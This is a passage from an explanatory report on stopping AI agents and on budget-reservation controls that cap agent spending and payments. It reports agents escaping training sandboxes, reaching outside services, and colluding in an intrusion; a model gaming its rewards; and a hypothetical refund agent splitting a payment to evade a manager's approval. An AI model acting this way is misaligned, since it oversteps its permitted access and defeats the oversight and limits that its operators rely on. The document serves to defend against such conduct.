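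| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | Not stated | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Not stated | "Briefly" for internal ones; all types running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training (inference) | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |

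Pausing research is easier than pausing refunds in one respect, because a company can return to an earlier checkpoint. In February, Anthropic saw a model learning to game its rewards, discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. An operator can also restore an earlier version of a refund agent, but that does not recover the money the agent has already paid out.

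### Restarting in stages

OpenAI lifted its July halt in stages. It first restored a limited and more secure way for models to run code, then checked whether each workload could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and tested its safeguards on smaller training runs before it ran the largest one.

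OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its next model, reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after the new security requirements were in place. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so the order of restarts did not depend on size alone. The post doesn't explain why the smaller runs had to wait longer.

Another incident occurred in September despite the requirements. An agent in training gained web access from an environment that was supposed to have none, and used it to reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, so the pause would have started on 20 September.

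OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of the research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, narrowed permissions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models now train without internet access, and OpenAI intends to keep them offline until it considers its safeguards adequate.

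A company could restart a refund agent the same way. At first, the agent might read orders and recommend refunds while a person pays them. Once the recommendations have been correct for several days, the company could let the agent pay refunds for one shop, and later for all three.

Outside checks on OpenAI's repairs are limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but they have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

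Anthropic resumed internal cyber evaluations after deploying a program that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations that run such evaluations had to agree to check the test environment's isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor the model continuously. Most reinforcement learning has resumed, but some high-risk environments must wait for a manual review and others for an updated version of the detection program. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses were meant to give it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

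In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults, and each repaired environment had to be recertified before it could return to training. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use. A manual review before a restart can fail in the same way as the June decision by OpenAI's on-call staff.

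*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI then turned those failures into new tests. An operator can do the same by saving the cases that led to a halt, such as a return that the agent refunded twice, and running them through the repaired agent before it handles real money.

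Staged restarts are costly. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company with one refund workflow would spend far less, but its shoppers would have to wait for refunds until the workflow restarted.

### Stand-down drills

A company can test a halt before it needs one. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access its systems and are no longer doing anything. The article recommends giving agents no access to systems until the organisation is sure they will stop.

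It also recommends testing agents together. Tests of single agents can miss what a group does. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The same problem can arise without an attack. Suppose the payment service is overloaded, so the refund agent can't pay for the boots and asks the invoice agent to send the $120 instead. If the operator then halts only the refund agent, that agent stops at once and its credentials no longer work, so a drill on it alone would succeed. But the invoice agent still has the request and can pay.

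The article reports no results from such drills and gives no detailed procedure. A drill for the three shops could work as follows, using a test account at the payment service:

1. List every agent, worker, timer and credential that the halt should cover.
2. Start a set of test refunds and leave them at different stages, including the queue, a retry and an open approval. Have one agent pass a task to another.
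3. Order the halt and note the time.
4. Try each agent's credentials from a separate program and confirm that the services reject them.
5. Watch the payment service's records for any new payment. Continue for longer than the longest timer or retry, or shorten those waits for the test.
6. Count any refund whose outcome is still unknown as a failed result until the payment service confirms what happened.
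7. Lift the halt for a few refunds and check that each one is paid exactly once.

The first step may be the hardest, because a drill can't detect an agent that nobody thought to watch, such as the copy that OpenAI's staff found six days after reporting that the work had stopped. To find unlisted agents, the company can compare its list with the records of outside services. If the payment service has received requests from a credential that isn't on the list, the list is missing an agent or program.

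### Who can interrupt an AI system

A drill within one company tests only the parts that company controls. Perez argues that agents are hard to stop mainly because control over their parts is divided among several organisations. An agent combines a model, tools, credentials, cloud servers and human users, so stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

For example, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and stopped it there without knowing where it came from, but the agents were still active inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July. Only OpenAI could end the runs, and it did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

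The table applies this division to the boots refund. Because the arrangement differs between companies, the entries are inferences from the cases described so far.

| Place to interrupt | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer or a cloud provider | Actions the model has already requested |
| The servers | The operator or a cloud provider | Requests already sent; work on other servers |
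| The harness and queue | The operator | Separate programs that the agent started |
| The credentials | The operator or the service that issued them | Access through other credentials; accepted requests |
| The payment | The payment service | The agent, which may try another route |

Pending actions continue because they pass from one organisation to another. The payment service could still refuse a $120 request that the harness has already sent, but it may not know about the halt. The operator needs an agreed way to tell the service, and someone there with the authority to act on the message.

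A halt by one organisation can also affect far more work than intended. Perez reports that on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing worldwide on 1 July. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, had been available to the public for three days. A company that had already moved its refund agent to that model would have had to switch models or wait up to 19 days.

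Suppliers can stop individual tasks too. OpenAI monitors customers' use of its Astra models and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. It warns that this can interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. People using ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool may be able to review the action before continuing. When a company's own software calls the model directly, as an unattended workflow normally does, the task simply stops. The operator therefore needs a way to find refunds left half finished.

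Perez also argues that stopping a system takes more than a working switch. Somebody must have the authority to use it, and the organisation must decide what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts. He cites a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Massachusetts in February. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. At OpenAI in June, the staff who knew about the agents' messages could have recommended a stop, but the leaders responsible did not learn how significant the messages were.

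Perez analyzed 1,213 of about 1,400 reported incidents he had collected to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. In roughly 80 percent of them, he found no instance of anyone stopping the system. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means. For harms such as false information, what was missing was mostly legal authority or an institution able to act. Two language models from different companies classified the incidents, so the percentages depend on how the models interpreted the reports.

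### Laws and bills on stopping AI

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and similar documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI. None fully explains how several organisations should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when they may restart. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore largely chose their own conditions for restarting.

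U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew. As described, it would bind companies such as OpenAI rather than a shop that uses their models to pay refunds. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button". In early October, Perez wrote that Congress had enacted no federal rules on stopping AI.

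The European Union's AI Act already has such a requirement. Under Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act treats uses such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, so an ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside the article. The Act is in force, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

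Perez objects that the article leaves the hard questions open, including who may order the stop and what counts as a safe state. For the boots refund, a safe state would have to include both a record of any payment whose outcome is unknown and a hold on further payments for the same return.

The British government rejected a national kill switch that Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, had proposed as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government replied that the country cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

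Those reasons apply to a switch for a whole country. They don't count against requiring a company to be able to stop its own agents, since the company controls the programs that run them. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, supports the government and argues that companies should instead be able to revoke one agent's access without stopping the rest of the business. It also claims that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented Anthropic's incidents or a flood of malicious software packages in May, which researchers attributed to OpenAI agents. But an earlier halt by OpenAI might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had their first alert two weeks before the break-in, and the company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

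## How OpenAI's example controller reserves money before each model call

Unlike a manual halt, a budget can block an agent's next step even if nobody has noticed a problem. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API*, published on 17 August 2026, gives the code for such a budget. A company's software uses the Responses API to send requests to OpenAI's models. The budget limits the fees the company pays for these model calls, not the money its agents move.

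OpenAI lets customers limit spending for a whole organisation or project, but those limits can't be used to check whether one support ticket has enough budget left for its next call. The controller therefore gives each run its own budget. Before every call, it reserves the most the call could cost, then settles the reservation when the reply arrives.

### The rule and the highest possible cost

The controller allows a call only if:

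spent + reserved + new reservation ≤ budget

"Spent" is the cost of finished calls, and "reserved" is the total set aside for calls whose cost is still unknown.

Model fees depend on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The controller can count the input tokens before the call, but not the output tokens, so it sets a limit on output tokens and budgets for the model to reach that limit.

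The price of the input is also uncertain. Input that the service has stored from an earlier call (cached input) is cheap, while some models charge extra for storing new input (a cache write). The controller assumes that every input token has the highest of these prices. With prices in dollars per million tokens, the formula is:

highest cost = (input tokens × highest input price + output limit × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

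### A two-cent budget for a support ticket

In OpenAI's example, a customer asks when an order will arrive, and the ticket has a budget of $0.02. The prices are invented: $4 per million tokens for ordinary input, $2 for cached input, $8 for cache writes and $20 for output. The request contains 1,200 input tokens, and the limit for the reply is 250. The controller therefore reserves:

(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0146

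The reply turns out to be cheaper. Of the input tokens, 300 were ordinary, 400 were cached and 500 were cache writes. The model wrote 200 output tokens. The actual cost is:

(300 × $4 + 400 × $2 + 500 × $8 + 200 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0100

The application then wants a second version of the reply, which needs another reservation of $0.0146.

| Step | Spent | Reserved | Still free |
|---|---|---|---|
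| Start | $0 | $0 | $0.0200 |
| First call begins | $0 | $0.0146 | $0.0054 |
| First call settles | $0.0100 | $0 | $0.0100 |
| Second call asks for $0.0146 | $0.0100 | $0 | $0.0100; refused |

If the second call had cost $0.01, like the first, it would have fitted the budget exactly. The controller refuses it because it could cost more. Reserving the worst-case cost keeps the run within its budget but also blocks some work the budget could have paid for.

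Lowering the limit on the reply's length would hardly help. Most of the $0.0046 difference between the first reservation and the actual cost came from the assumed price of the input. For the second call, the controller must reserve $0.0096 for the input alone, which leaves enough for 20 output tokens, a tenth of the first reply's length.

The loss matters less with a larger budget. If $0.01 calls run one at a time, a $1 budget allows 99 instead of 100 because the controller refuses only the last one, whereas in the two-cent example it refuses one of two. An operator could reserve the average cost instead, but a few expensive replies could then exceed the budget. The discounts that the SEC allows for some trading strategies carry a similar risk.

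Reservations also tend to grow during a run, because an agent sends the conversation so far with each new request and that history counts as input. With 5,000 input tokens, the reservation in the example rises to $0.045. The controller is therefore most likely to refuse a call late in a job. A refund agent could run out of budget after refunding $120 for the boots but before writing to the shopper.

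### Two calls at once

Suppose the application starts two calls for the same ticket at once, one for the reply and one for an internal summary, and each costs the full $0.0146.

| Step | Checking only what has been spent | Reserving first |
|---|---|---|
| First call asks to start | Nothing spent yet; allowed | $0.0146 reserved; allowed |
| Second call asks to start | Still nothing spent; allowed | Only $0.0054 free; refused |
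| Final cost | $0.0292 | $0.0146 |

Without reservations, the two calls exceed the budget by 46 percent. The excess grows with the number of calls. Fifty simultaneous calls at $0.01 each would all pass the check and cost $0.50, or 25 times the budget.

To reserve money, the controller checks that enough is free and then updates the reserved total. If two calls both complete the check before either updates the total, both can pass even if the budget covers only one. OpenAI's example prevents this with a lock that lets only one call at a time go through the two steps. The controller holds the lock only during these steps, so two model calls can still run at the same time if the budget covers both.

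A refusal may be temporary when several calls run at once. A $0.05 budget would exactly cover five simultaneous calls that cost $0.01 each, but each call must first reserve $0.0146, so only three can start. The fourth fits once two of them have settled, but the fifth never does, because only $0.01 remains after the first four settle. The controller reports the same error whether other calls have reserved the money or the run has already spent it, so an application that stops at the first refusal would lose the fourth call unnecessarily.

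### Why several workers need a shared store

The lock works only inside one running copy of the program. If ten workers on different servers each keep their own record of the ticket's budget, each record shows $0.02 available and each worker reserves $0.0146. Together they can spend $0.146 on that ticket.

For this case, OpenAI recommends a shared store that checks the budget and makes the reservation in a single operation. A database could do this with one conditional command, such as "add $0.0146 to the reserved total if the new total stays within the budget". If a worker instead reads the total with one command and changes it with another, a second worker can read the old total in between, which is the same problem the lock prevented.

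A shared store also keeps the spending record when a worker restarts. The example controller keeps its figures in memory, so a worker that restarted and recreated the budget would show nothing spent. But if a worker crashes during a call, its reservation remains in the shared store with no program responsible for it. The operator then needs a procedure to find out what the call cost before anyone returns the money to the budget.

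### Interrupted calls and retries

A model call that appears to fail can still cost money. In OpenAI's sample settings, the program stops waiting after 60 seconds, but the service may continue processing the request and charge for it.

The controller therefore keeps the reservation and permanently blocks the run. If the first call for the ticket is interrupted, $0.0146 stays reserved, and the run can't use the remaining $0.0054 either. If the controller released the money, a new call could reserve it, and the two calls together could cost $0.0292.

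The controller also blocks the run when:

- the reply comes from a different model or at a different service level than the one requested
- the reply lacks usable token counts
- the actual cost exceeds the reservation
- the reply is incomplete, even if it reports its cost, which the controller then records

The last condition can end ordinary runs, because a reply that reaches the 250-token limit would presumably count as incomplete. A model's hidden reasoning counts as output, so a model that reasons at length could reach the limit before it has written much of the reply. Raising the limit would end fewer runs early but make each reservation larger.

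Blocking a whole ticket over one and a half cents is strict, but the company can start a new run for it. Each new run gets its own budget, so if the system automatically starts another run whenever one is blocked, the ticket's total cost has no limit unless a second budget covers all of its runs.

The controller will not run with a client that has automatic retries switched on, because retries could cost more than the amount reserved. Many client libraries, the ready-made code that sends requests to a service, repeat a failed request without reporting the repeat to the program that made it. If the library sent the same request three times and the service charged for each attempt, the cost could reach $0.0438 against a single reservation of $0.0146. A developer who wants retries can have the application make each attempt as a separate call with its own reservation, as long as the earlier attempt's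 reservation stays in place until its cost is known.

### Charges outside the budget

The controller counts only the price of tokens in ordinary requests. It leaves out the extra fees that OpenAI's hosted tools can carry, such as a charge for each web search on top of the tokens used. It also leaves out storage, regional prices, higher rates for very long inputs and charges specific to one customer's account. The code doesn't support streamed replies, background requests or agents whose loop runs on OpenAI's servers.

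The controller also can't detect price changes. A developer must enter the real prices and the date they were checked before the controller will send a real request. If every price later doubled and nobody updated the entries, the controller would reserve and record only half of what it should.

The same rule can protect money that an agent pays out, such as refunds. The arithmetic is easier because the agent knows the amount of a refund before paying it. The reservation equals that amount, so it doesn't block any refund that the budget can cover.

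### Limits that compare recorded spending

Many commercial limits count only what an agent has already spent. They are easier to set up than a reservation system because the vendor doesn't need to estimate the next call's cost. They also don't refuse affordable work in advance, but they may not stop the agent until it has overspent.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a gateway that passes requests to AI models. According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, the gateway checks the recorded total before each request and blocks the request if any limit is already over budget. It records a request's cost only after the request finishes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can exceed the limit. Suppose a shop has a daily limit of $10 and a recorded total of $9.99. If its agents then send 200 requests at once, each costing $0.05, all 200 pass the check and the total reaches $19.99.

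Redpanda, a data-processing company, has a similar gateway that gives each agent its own budget. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* describes the budget as a "hard spending cap", but the gateway rejects requests only after recorded spending reaches the limit. If the gateway records costs promptly, an agent that makes one call at a time should exceed the limit by less than the price of one call. An agent that makes many calls at once could exceed it by more.

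Redpanda's gateway also fails open when it can't read the budget or the current spending, whereas OpenAI's controller stops the run when it can't confirm a cost. Failing open keeps agents working during a database fault, which may suit model fees better than it suits refunds.

Snowflake, which sells a data platform with its own agents, checks spending periodically. According to its *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, a limit can take effect up to eight hours after an agent exceeds it, or up to two hours with a faster option. The budget only sends notifications unless the customer writes a procedure that revokes access to the agent.

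The possible excess depends mainly on how fast the agent spends and how long the control takes to react:

overshoot ≈ spending rate × delay + cost of requests already under way

Suppose a Snowflake customer sets a monthly limit of 10,000 credits, Snowflake's unit of charge, and a faulty agent uses 500 credits an hour. In eight hours, the agent can exceed the limit by 4,000 credits. With the faster option, the excess is 1,000 credits. Snowflake recommends choosing thresholds that allow for the delay. In this example, the customer would have to revoke access at 6,000 credits to stay within the limit with an eight-hour delay. Choosing that threshold requires estimating how fast a faulty agent could spend, which is hard to do before a fault occurs.

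### The $82,314 bill from a stolen key

In February 2026, a small company reportedly received a bill for $82,314 after someone stole its API key, the password its software used to access Google's Gemini AI models. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* credits the story to The Register, which covered it in March, and traces it to a developer's post on Reddit. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* identifies the poster as the user RatonVaquero, one of three developers at a company in Mexico.

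The company normally spent about $180 a month. According to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, the thief used the key on 11 and 12 February, mostly to generate images and text. Google reportedly told the company that customers are responsible for protecting their own keys. The developers said they had made no obvious mistake, and they filed a complaint with the FBI. These details all come from the developer's own account, and neither Tom's Hardware nor Maruccia cites independent confirmation of the bill.

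According to Tom's Hardware, Google at the time let developers limit requests per minute or per day, and Google Cloud customers could set alerts for a certain dollar amount. An alert would have notified the company of the theft but would not have stopped it.

Google introduced a spending cap for individual projects on 16 March, a month after the theft. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, say the cap has a delay of about ten minutes and that customers pay for anything they use in that time. On average, the thief spent about $1,715 an hour, or $29 a minute. The table shows how much more the thief would have spent at that rate after the company reached a limit.

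| Delay before the limit takes effect | Additional spending |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes (Google's project cap) | $286 |
| 2 hours (as with Snowflake's faster option) | $3,430 |
| 8 hours (as with Snowflake's standard option) | $13,719 |

A project cap of $500 would therefore probably have limited the bill to about $800, less than 1 percent of the reported amount. The excess would have been larger if the thief had spent faster. If the whole bill had built up in five hours, ten minutes of use would have cost about $2,700.

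Requests already under way when a cap takes effect could also raise the total, because they run to completion and the customer pays for them, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. If an administrator lifts a cap after it has taken effect, the cap does not apply again that month unless somebody raises the amount. A company that lifted the cap to restore its service before replacing the stolen key would therefore have been unprotected again. Google's *Billing* adds that batch jobs and agent sessions can exceed a project cap because they run for a long time.

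Google now also sets a monthly limit for each customer's whole account, but this might not have helped much. The limit starts at $250 and rises to $2,000 and then to at least $20,000 as the customer's total payments grow. A company that spends $180 a month passes the $1,000 in total payments required for the highest level after six months. Its automatic limit could then be more than 100 times its normal monthly bill. A cap chosen by the company would have protected it better.

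A controller like OpenAI's, built into the company's own software, would not have stopped the thief, who could use the stolen key to send requests straight to Google. The owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop described the same weakness in a forum post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, after a bill of about $14,000. The limits in the shop's app applied only to traffic that went through the app. A company therefore needs both a reservation system that keeps its own agents within their budgets and a cap at the provider that also covers stolen keys.

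### Earlier uses in databases and telephone networks

Reservations are much older than AI agents. Databases commonly prevent two programs from changing the same number at once by locking it until the first program finishes. If that program is waiting for a person to make a decision, any other program that needs to change the number has to wait too. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) proposed setting aside only the quantity each program might need. The name comes from banking, where part of an account's balance is held for a particular purpose. O'Neil built on work by Gawlick and Reuter, and Reuter's method already tracked the range within which a number could end up.

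O'Neil's main example is a warehouse with 100 items in stock:

1. The first program sets aside 50 items. The final stock could now be anywhere from 50, if it takes them, to 100, if it doesn't.
2. A second program asks for 50 items on condition that at least 20 remain. The system refuses, because the stock could fall to zero.
3. The second program asks for 20 items on condition that at least 30 remain. The system agrees, and the lowest possible stock is now 30.
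4. The first program asks for 20 more. The system refuses, because this would break the condition it has already accepted from the second program.

When a program finishes, the system returns any items the program set aside but did not use, which corresponds to settling a reservation. If the program abandons its work, the system returns everything it set aside, which corresponds to releasing the reservation. The lowest possible stock corresponds to the free part of an agent's budget, because both are calculated as if every open reservation will be used in full. O'Neil compares initially setting aside more than a program needs to taking an advance on travel expenses.

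Telephone networks use the same method for prepaid credit. A customer may make a call and use mobile data at the same time, and both draw on one balance. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, 2019) sets out RFC 8506, a standard for charging for such services in real time. The network checks the balance, reserves credit, deducts what the customer used and refunds the rest.

Suppose a customer has $5 and calls cost $0.10 a minute. The network could reserve $1, enough for ten minutes, and leave $4 for other services. If the customer hangs up after four minutes, the network deducts $0.40 and returns $0.60. If the call lasts longer, the network reports the used credit and requests another reservation before the first runs out, so it never has to reserve the cost of the longest possible call.

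The standard also addresses several problems that arise with OpenAI's controller. If the price of mobile data may rise during use, the network should grant only as much data as the reserved credit would cover at the higher price. OpenAI similarly assumes the most expensive kind of input. Bertz warns that many small reservations can split an account's credit into separate pieces, and describes a shared pool that several services can use. A reservation can also have an expiry time, after which the network must report how much the customer has used. For agents, a similar deadline could alert an operator to a reservation left behind by a crashed worker, but the money should stay reserved until somebody confirms the cost.

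When a prepaid balance is nearly empty, the charging system can mark a reservation as the last one. The network can then let the customer reach a page for adding credit instead of cutting off every service. OpenAI's controller has no such feature and refuses any call that doesn't fit the remaining budget. A developer could add a similar feature by keeping part of the budget for the end of a job, so that an agent that has paid for the boots can still tell the shopper about her refund.

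## How shared budget reservations limit an action that is split into smaller ones

A hiking club returns 15 pairs of boots, and the shoe shop owes it $1,800. The shop lets its refund agent pay up to $500 at a time, and a manager has to approve anything larger. When the agent requests the $1,800, the payment program rejects it as too large. The agent then sends four refunds of $450. Each is below the per-action cap, so the club gets the full amount without the manager's approval. The agent may only be trying to finish the job, since an error message about the size of a payment makes smaller payments an obvious next step.

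Reserving money before each refund doesn't prevent this if the four refunds draw only on the shop's large daily budget. They also have to share a budget for the parent action, the $1,800 refund the agent intended. Cycles (2026), an open protocol for agent budgets, lets one request reserve money from several budgets at once.

A program that follows the protocol makes, settles and releases its reservations through a budget server. Companies can run the developers' example server or write their own.

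The developers list four "core guarantees": a reservation covers all its budgets or none, simultaneous requests can't overbook a shared budget, the same action can't settle twice, and no spending goes unrecorded. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of these claims. An automatic check in the project's repository tests the format of the specification, not how a server behaves. In April, the repository had three stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and no forks (copies made by other developers), so few outsiders seem to have worked with it.

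The documentation also doesn't fully support the fourth claim. By default, the server does not record a cost that exceeds its reservation, and Cycles acknowledges that this leaves the accounts incomplete when the work has already happened.

### One request, several budgets

Cycles has six levels of scope in a fixed order: tenant, workspace, app, workflow, agent and toolset. A request names the levels that apply to it. For the club's refund, the payment program could name the tenant "shoe-shop", the app "refunds" and the workflow "case-1042". According to Cycles, the server turns such a request into nested scopes:

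- shoe-shop
- shoe-shop / refunds
- shoe-shop / refunds / case-1042

For each scope, the server calculates how much money is free:

free = allocated − spent − reserved − debt

"Allocated" is the size of the budget, and debt arises only if the operator allows overdrafts. If all three scopes have at least $450 free, the server reserves the same $450 in each. Otherwise, it reserves nothing and refuses the request.

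A program that made three separate reservations might reserve $450 from the shop's budget, then find the case's budget empty and have to return the money. In the meantime, the server could refuse another shopper's refund because the $450 was reserved, even though nobody was going to spend it.

*AESP* (2026), another proposed protocol for agent spending, approves an action if it satisfies any one of the agent's policies, so an operator can add a temporary emergency policy without rewriting the others. But a broad policy would also allow a refund that the policy for a single case prohibits, whereas Cycles applies the tightest budget.

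An operator can still lose a limit through a configuration mistake. The documentation is inconsistent about scopes that have no budget. According to Cycles, the server skips them under the specification, as long as at least one scope in the request has a budget. But Cycles' guide to allocating budgets describes an example server that treats an unconfigured scope as having no money. If the operator forgot to create the budget for case 1042, the specification's rule would allow all four refunds, while the example server would refuse them all.

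Leaving out a level also changes the scope. If the refund agent's requests name the app but another agent's don't, the other agent's payments for the same case fall under "shoe-shop / case-1042", so the two agents don't share a budget for the case.

The highest level is the tenant, so no budget covers all three shops together. The company could register itself as the tenant and each shop as a workspace, which would give it a budget for the whole fleet. But the server separates customers' budgets by tenant, so that check would no longer separate the shops.

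### A $500 budget for the whole refund

Suppose the operator gives case 1042 a budget of $500, the most that the shop is willing to refund without the manager.

| Refund | Per-action cap of $500 | Free in the case's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $450 | Passes | $500 | Allowed; $50 left |
| Second $450 | Passes | $50 | Refused |
| Third $450 | Passes | $50 | Refused |
| Fourth $450 | Passes | $50 | Refused |

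The club has received $450, and the manager has to decide about the other $1,350. If she approves it, the operator raises the case's budget to $1,800, and the new limit applies from the next reservation. The agent can then send the three remaining refunds of $450 each. The split no longer matters because a person has approved the total.

The limit also holds if four workers send the refunds at the same moment, provided that the server reserves money as the developers claim. It still holds if several agents share the work, as long as they all name the same case. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated environments, has a similar rule for its own agent budgets, where agents that name the same budget draw on one shared amount. Docker's reason is that if each agent had its own allowance, a run could multiply its budget by starting more helper agents.

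Cycles has no level called "parent action", but its documentation gives two ways to represent one. Its guide to tenant, workflow and run budgets puts each run's identifier in "dimensions", a field for custom labels. But the current protocol version lets servers ignore that field when they check budgets, and a server that ignored it would allow all four refunds. The allocation guide instead puts the run's identifier in the workflow field, as in the example of case 1042. Servers must check the workflow level if it has a budget.

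The case's budget should not refill each day. If it did, the agent could pay $450 a day and finish the $1,800 refund on the fourth day.

A case's budget also shouldn't exceed what the shop owes. For the single pair of boots, a $500 budget would let the agent pay the same $120 four times, for a total of $480. A $120 budget would stop the second payment. The operator can set each case's budget to the amount owed or $500, whichever is smaller.

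### Where the parent's identifier comes from

The four refunds share a budget only if they carry the same case number. If the agent fills in that number itself, it can write 1042 on the first refund and invent a new number for each of the others. If the server skips scopes without a budget, the invented cases have no limit of their own, and those three refunds count only against the shop's larger budgets.

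The identifier should therefore come from a program that the agent can't change. For example, when the warehouse scans the club's parcel, the returns system can create the case number and store it with the job. The agent's refund tool has a field for the amount but not for the case number, which the payment program adds from the job's record.

The payment program must also make sure the reservation matches the payment. Cycles doesn't see the payment and relies on the caller to state the amount, so an agent that could both reserve and pay might reserve $1 and pay $450. *TrustBound* (2026), a paper on payments that agents initiate, describes a service that prevents a similar mismatch by taking the amount only from the signed checkout. In the paper's example, the service rejects a $200 checkout when separate data gives the price as $1. For refunds, one ordinary program can reserve the amount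 and then send exactly that amount.

Tying a budget to a genuine identifier doesn't limit total spending if the agent can create more identifiers. Suppose the shop lets its agent open a case when a shopper reports a lost parcel, and each new case automatically receives a $500 budget. The agent can open four cases and pay the club $450 from each. Every case number is real and every case stays within its budget, but the club gets $1,800 without approval.

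Only a wider budget can then limit the total. In an earlier example, the shoe shop received 30 returns an hour. At $120 each, eight hours of returns cost $28,800, so a daily budget of $30,000 would cover normal business. On a day with no other refunds, a faulty agent that kept opening cases could make 66 refunds of $450, worth $29,700, before the server refused one. The daily budget would limit the faulty agent's total but would not stop the club's refund.

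The operator could add a smaller budget for refunds on cases that the agent opened itself. A budget of $1,000 a day would cover two refunds of $450 but not the third. The operator could also use the order number as the parent's identifier, so that all cases about one order share a budget. But a shopper who returned a second item from the same order might then have to wait for the manager.

The Cycles protocol leaves refilling a daily budget to a separate administration program, whose reset command sets a new total. According to the documented formula, earlier spending is still subtracted from that total. If the shop had spent $28,800 and reset the budget to $30,000, it would have only $1,200 available the next morning. An operator should test whether the command clears earlier spending before relying on it.

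### Retries and separate refunds

The server can use the case number and the idempotency key together to distinguish retries, splits and separate refunds. A retry repeats the same payment. A split adds another payment towards the same goal, and a separate refund has its own goal.

| Request | Case | Idempotency key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $450 for the club | 1042 | A | Reserves $450 |
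| Retry of that refund | 1042 | A | Reserves nothing more |
| Another $450 for the club | 1042 | B | Refused, because only $50 is free |
| $120 for another shopper | 1043 | C | Reserves $120 from that case's budget |

According to Cycles' *Reserve budget for a planned action (concurrency-safe)*, the server returns the original response to a repeated request, including the original reservation's identifier. If a request reuses a key with a different amount, the server returns an error, so an agent can't retry a $450 refund as a $400 one under the same key.

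This key protects only the budget's records, so the payment itself still needs its own idempotency key at the payment service.

If the agent creates a new key for each attempt, the server can't distinguish a retry from a split. For the club's refund, the case has only $50 left, so the server refuses the extra $450. The agent may stop early, but the club doesn't get paid twice.

Some splits are legitimate. The shop might refund $300 to the club's card and give the club $150 in store credit. Both payments belong to the same case, and the server allows them because their $450 total is within the case's $500 budget. The budget doesn't limit the number of payments.

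An operator who also wants to limit the number of refunds could use another of Cycles' units, "risk points". If each refund used one point, a case with two points would allow only two refunds, whatever their size. The same unit could limit messages or other effects that have no price. But each reservation in Cycles covers only one unit, so a refund that needed both dollars and points would require two reservations. If the server granted the dollars but refused the point, the payment program would have to release the dollars.

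### Purchasing cards and the ban on splitting

Organisations had to stop people splitting purchases to get around spending limits long before AI agents existed. Many give employees purchasing cards, which limit the size of each payment, and forbid them to split a purchase to stay under the limit. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, has long forbidden officials to break one requirement into several purchases merely to avoid the rules for larger purchases.

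Suppliers can split charges too. A presentation on the website of The IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, describes a vendor that divides one large purchase into several invoices, each just under the $10,000 limit for automatic approval, so nobody reviews any of them.

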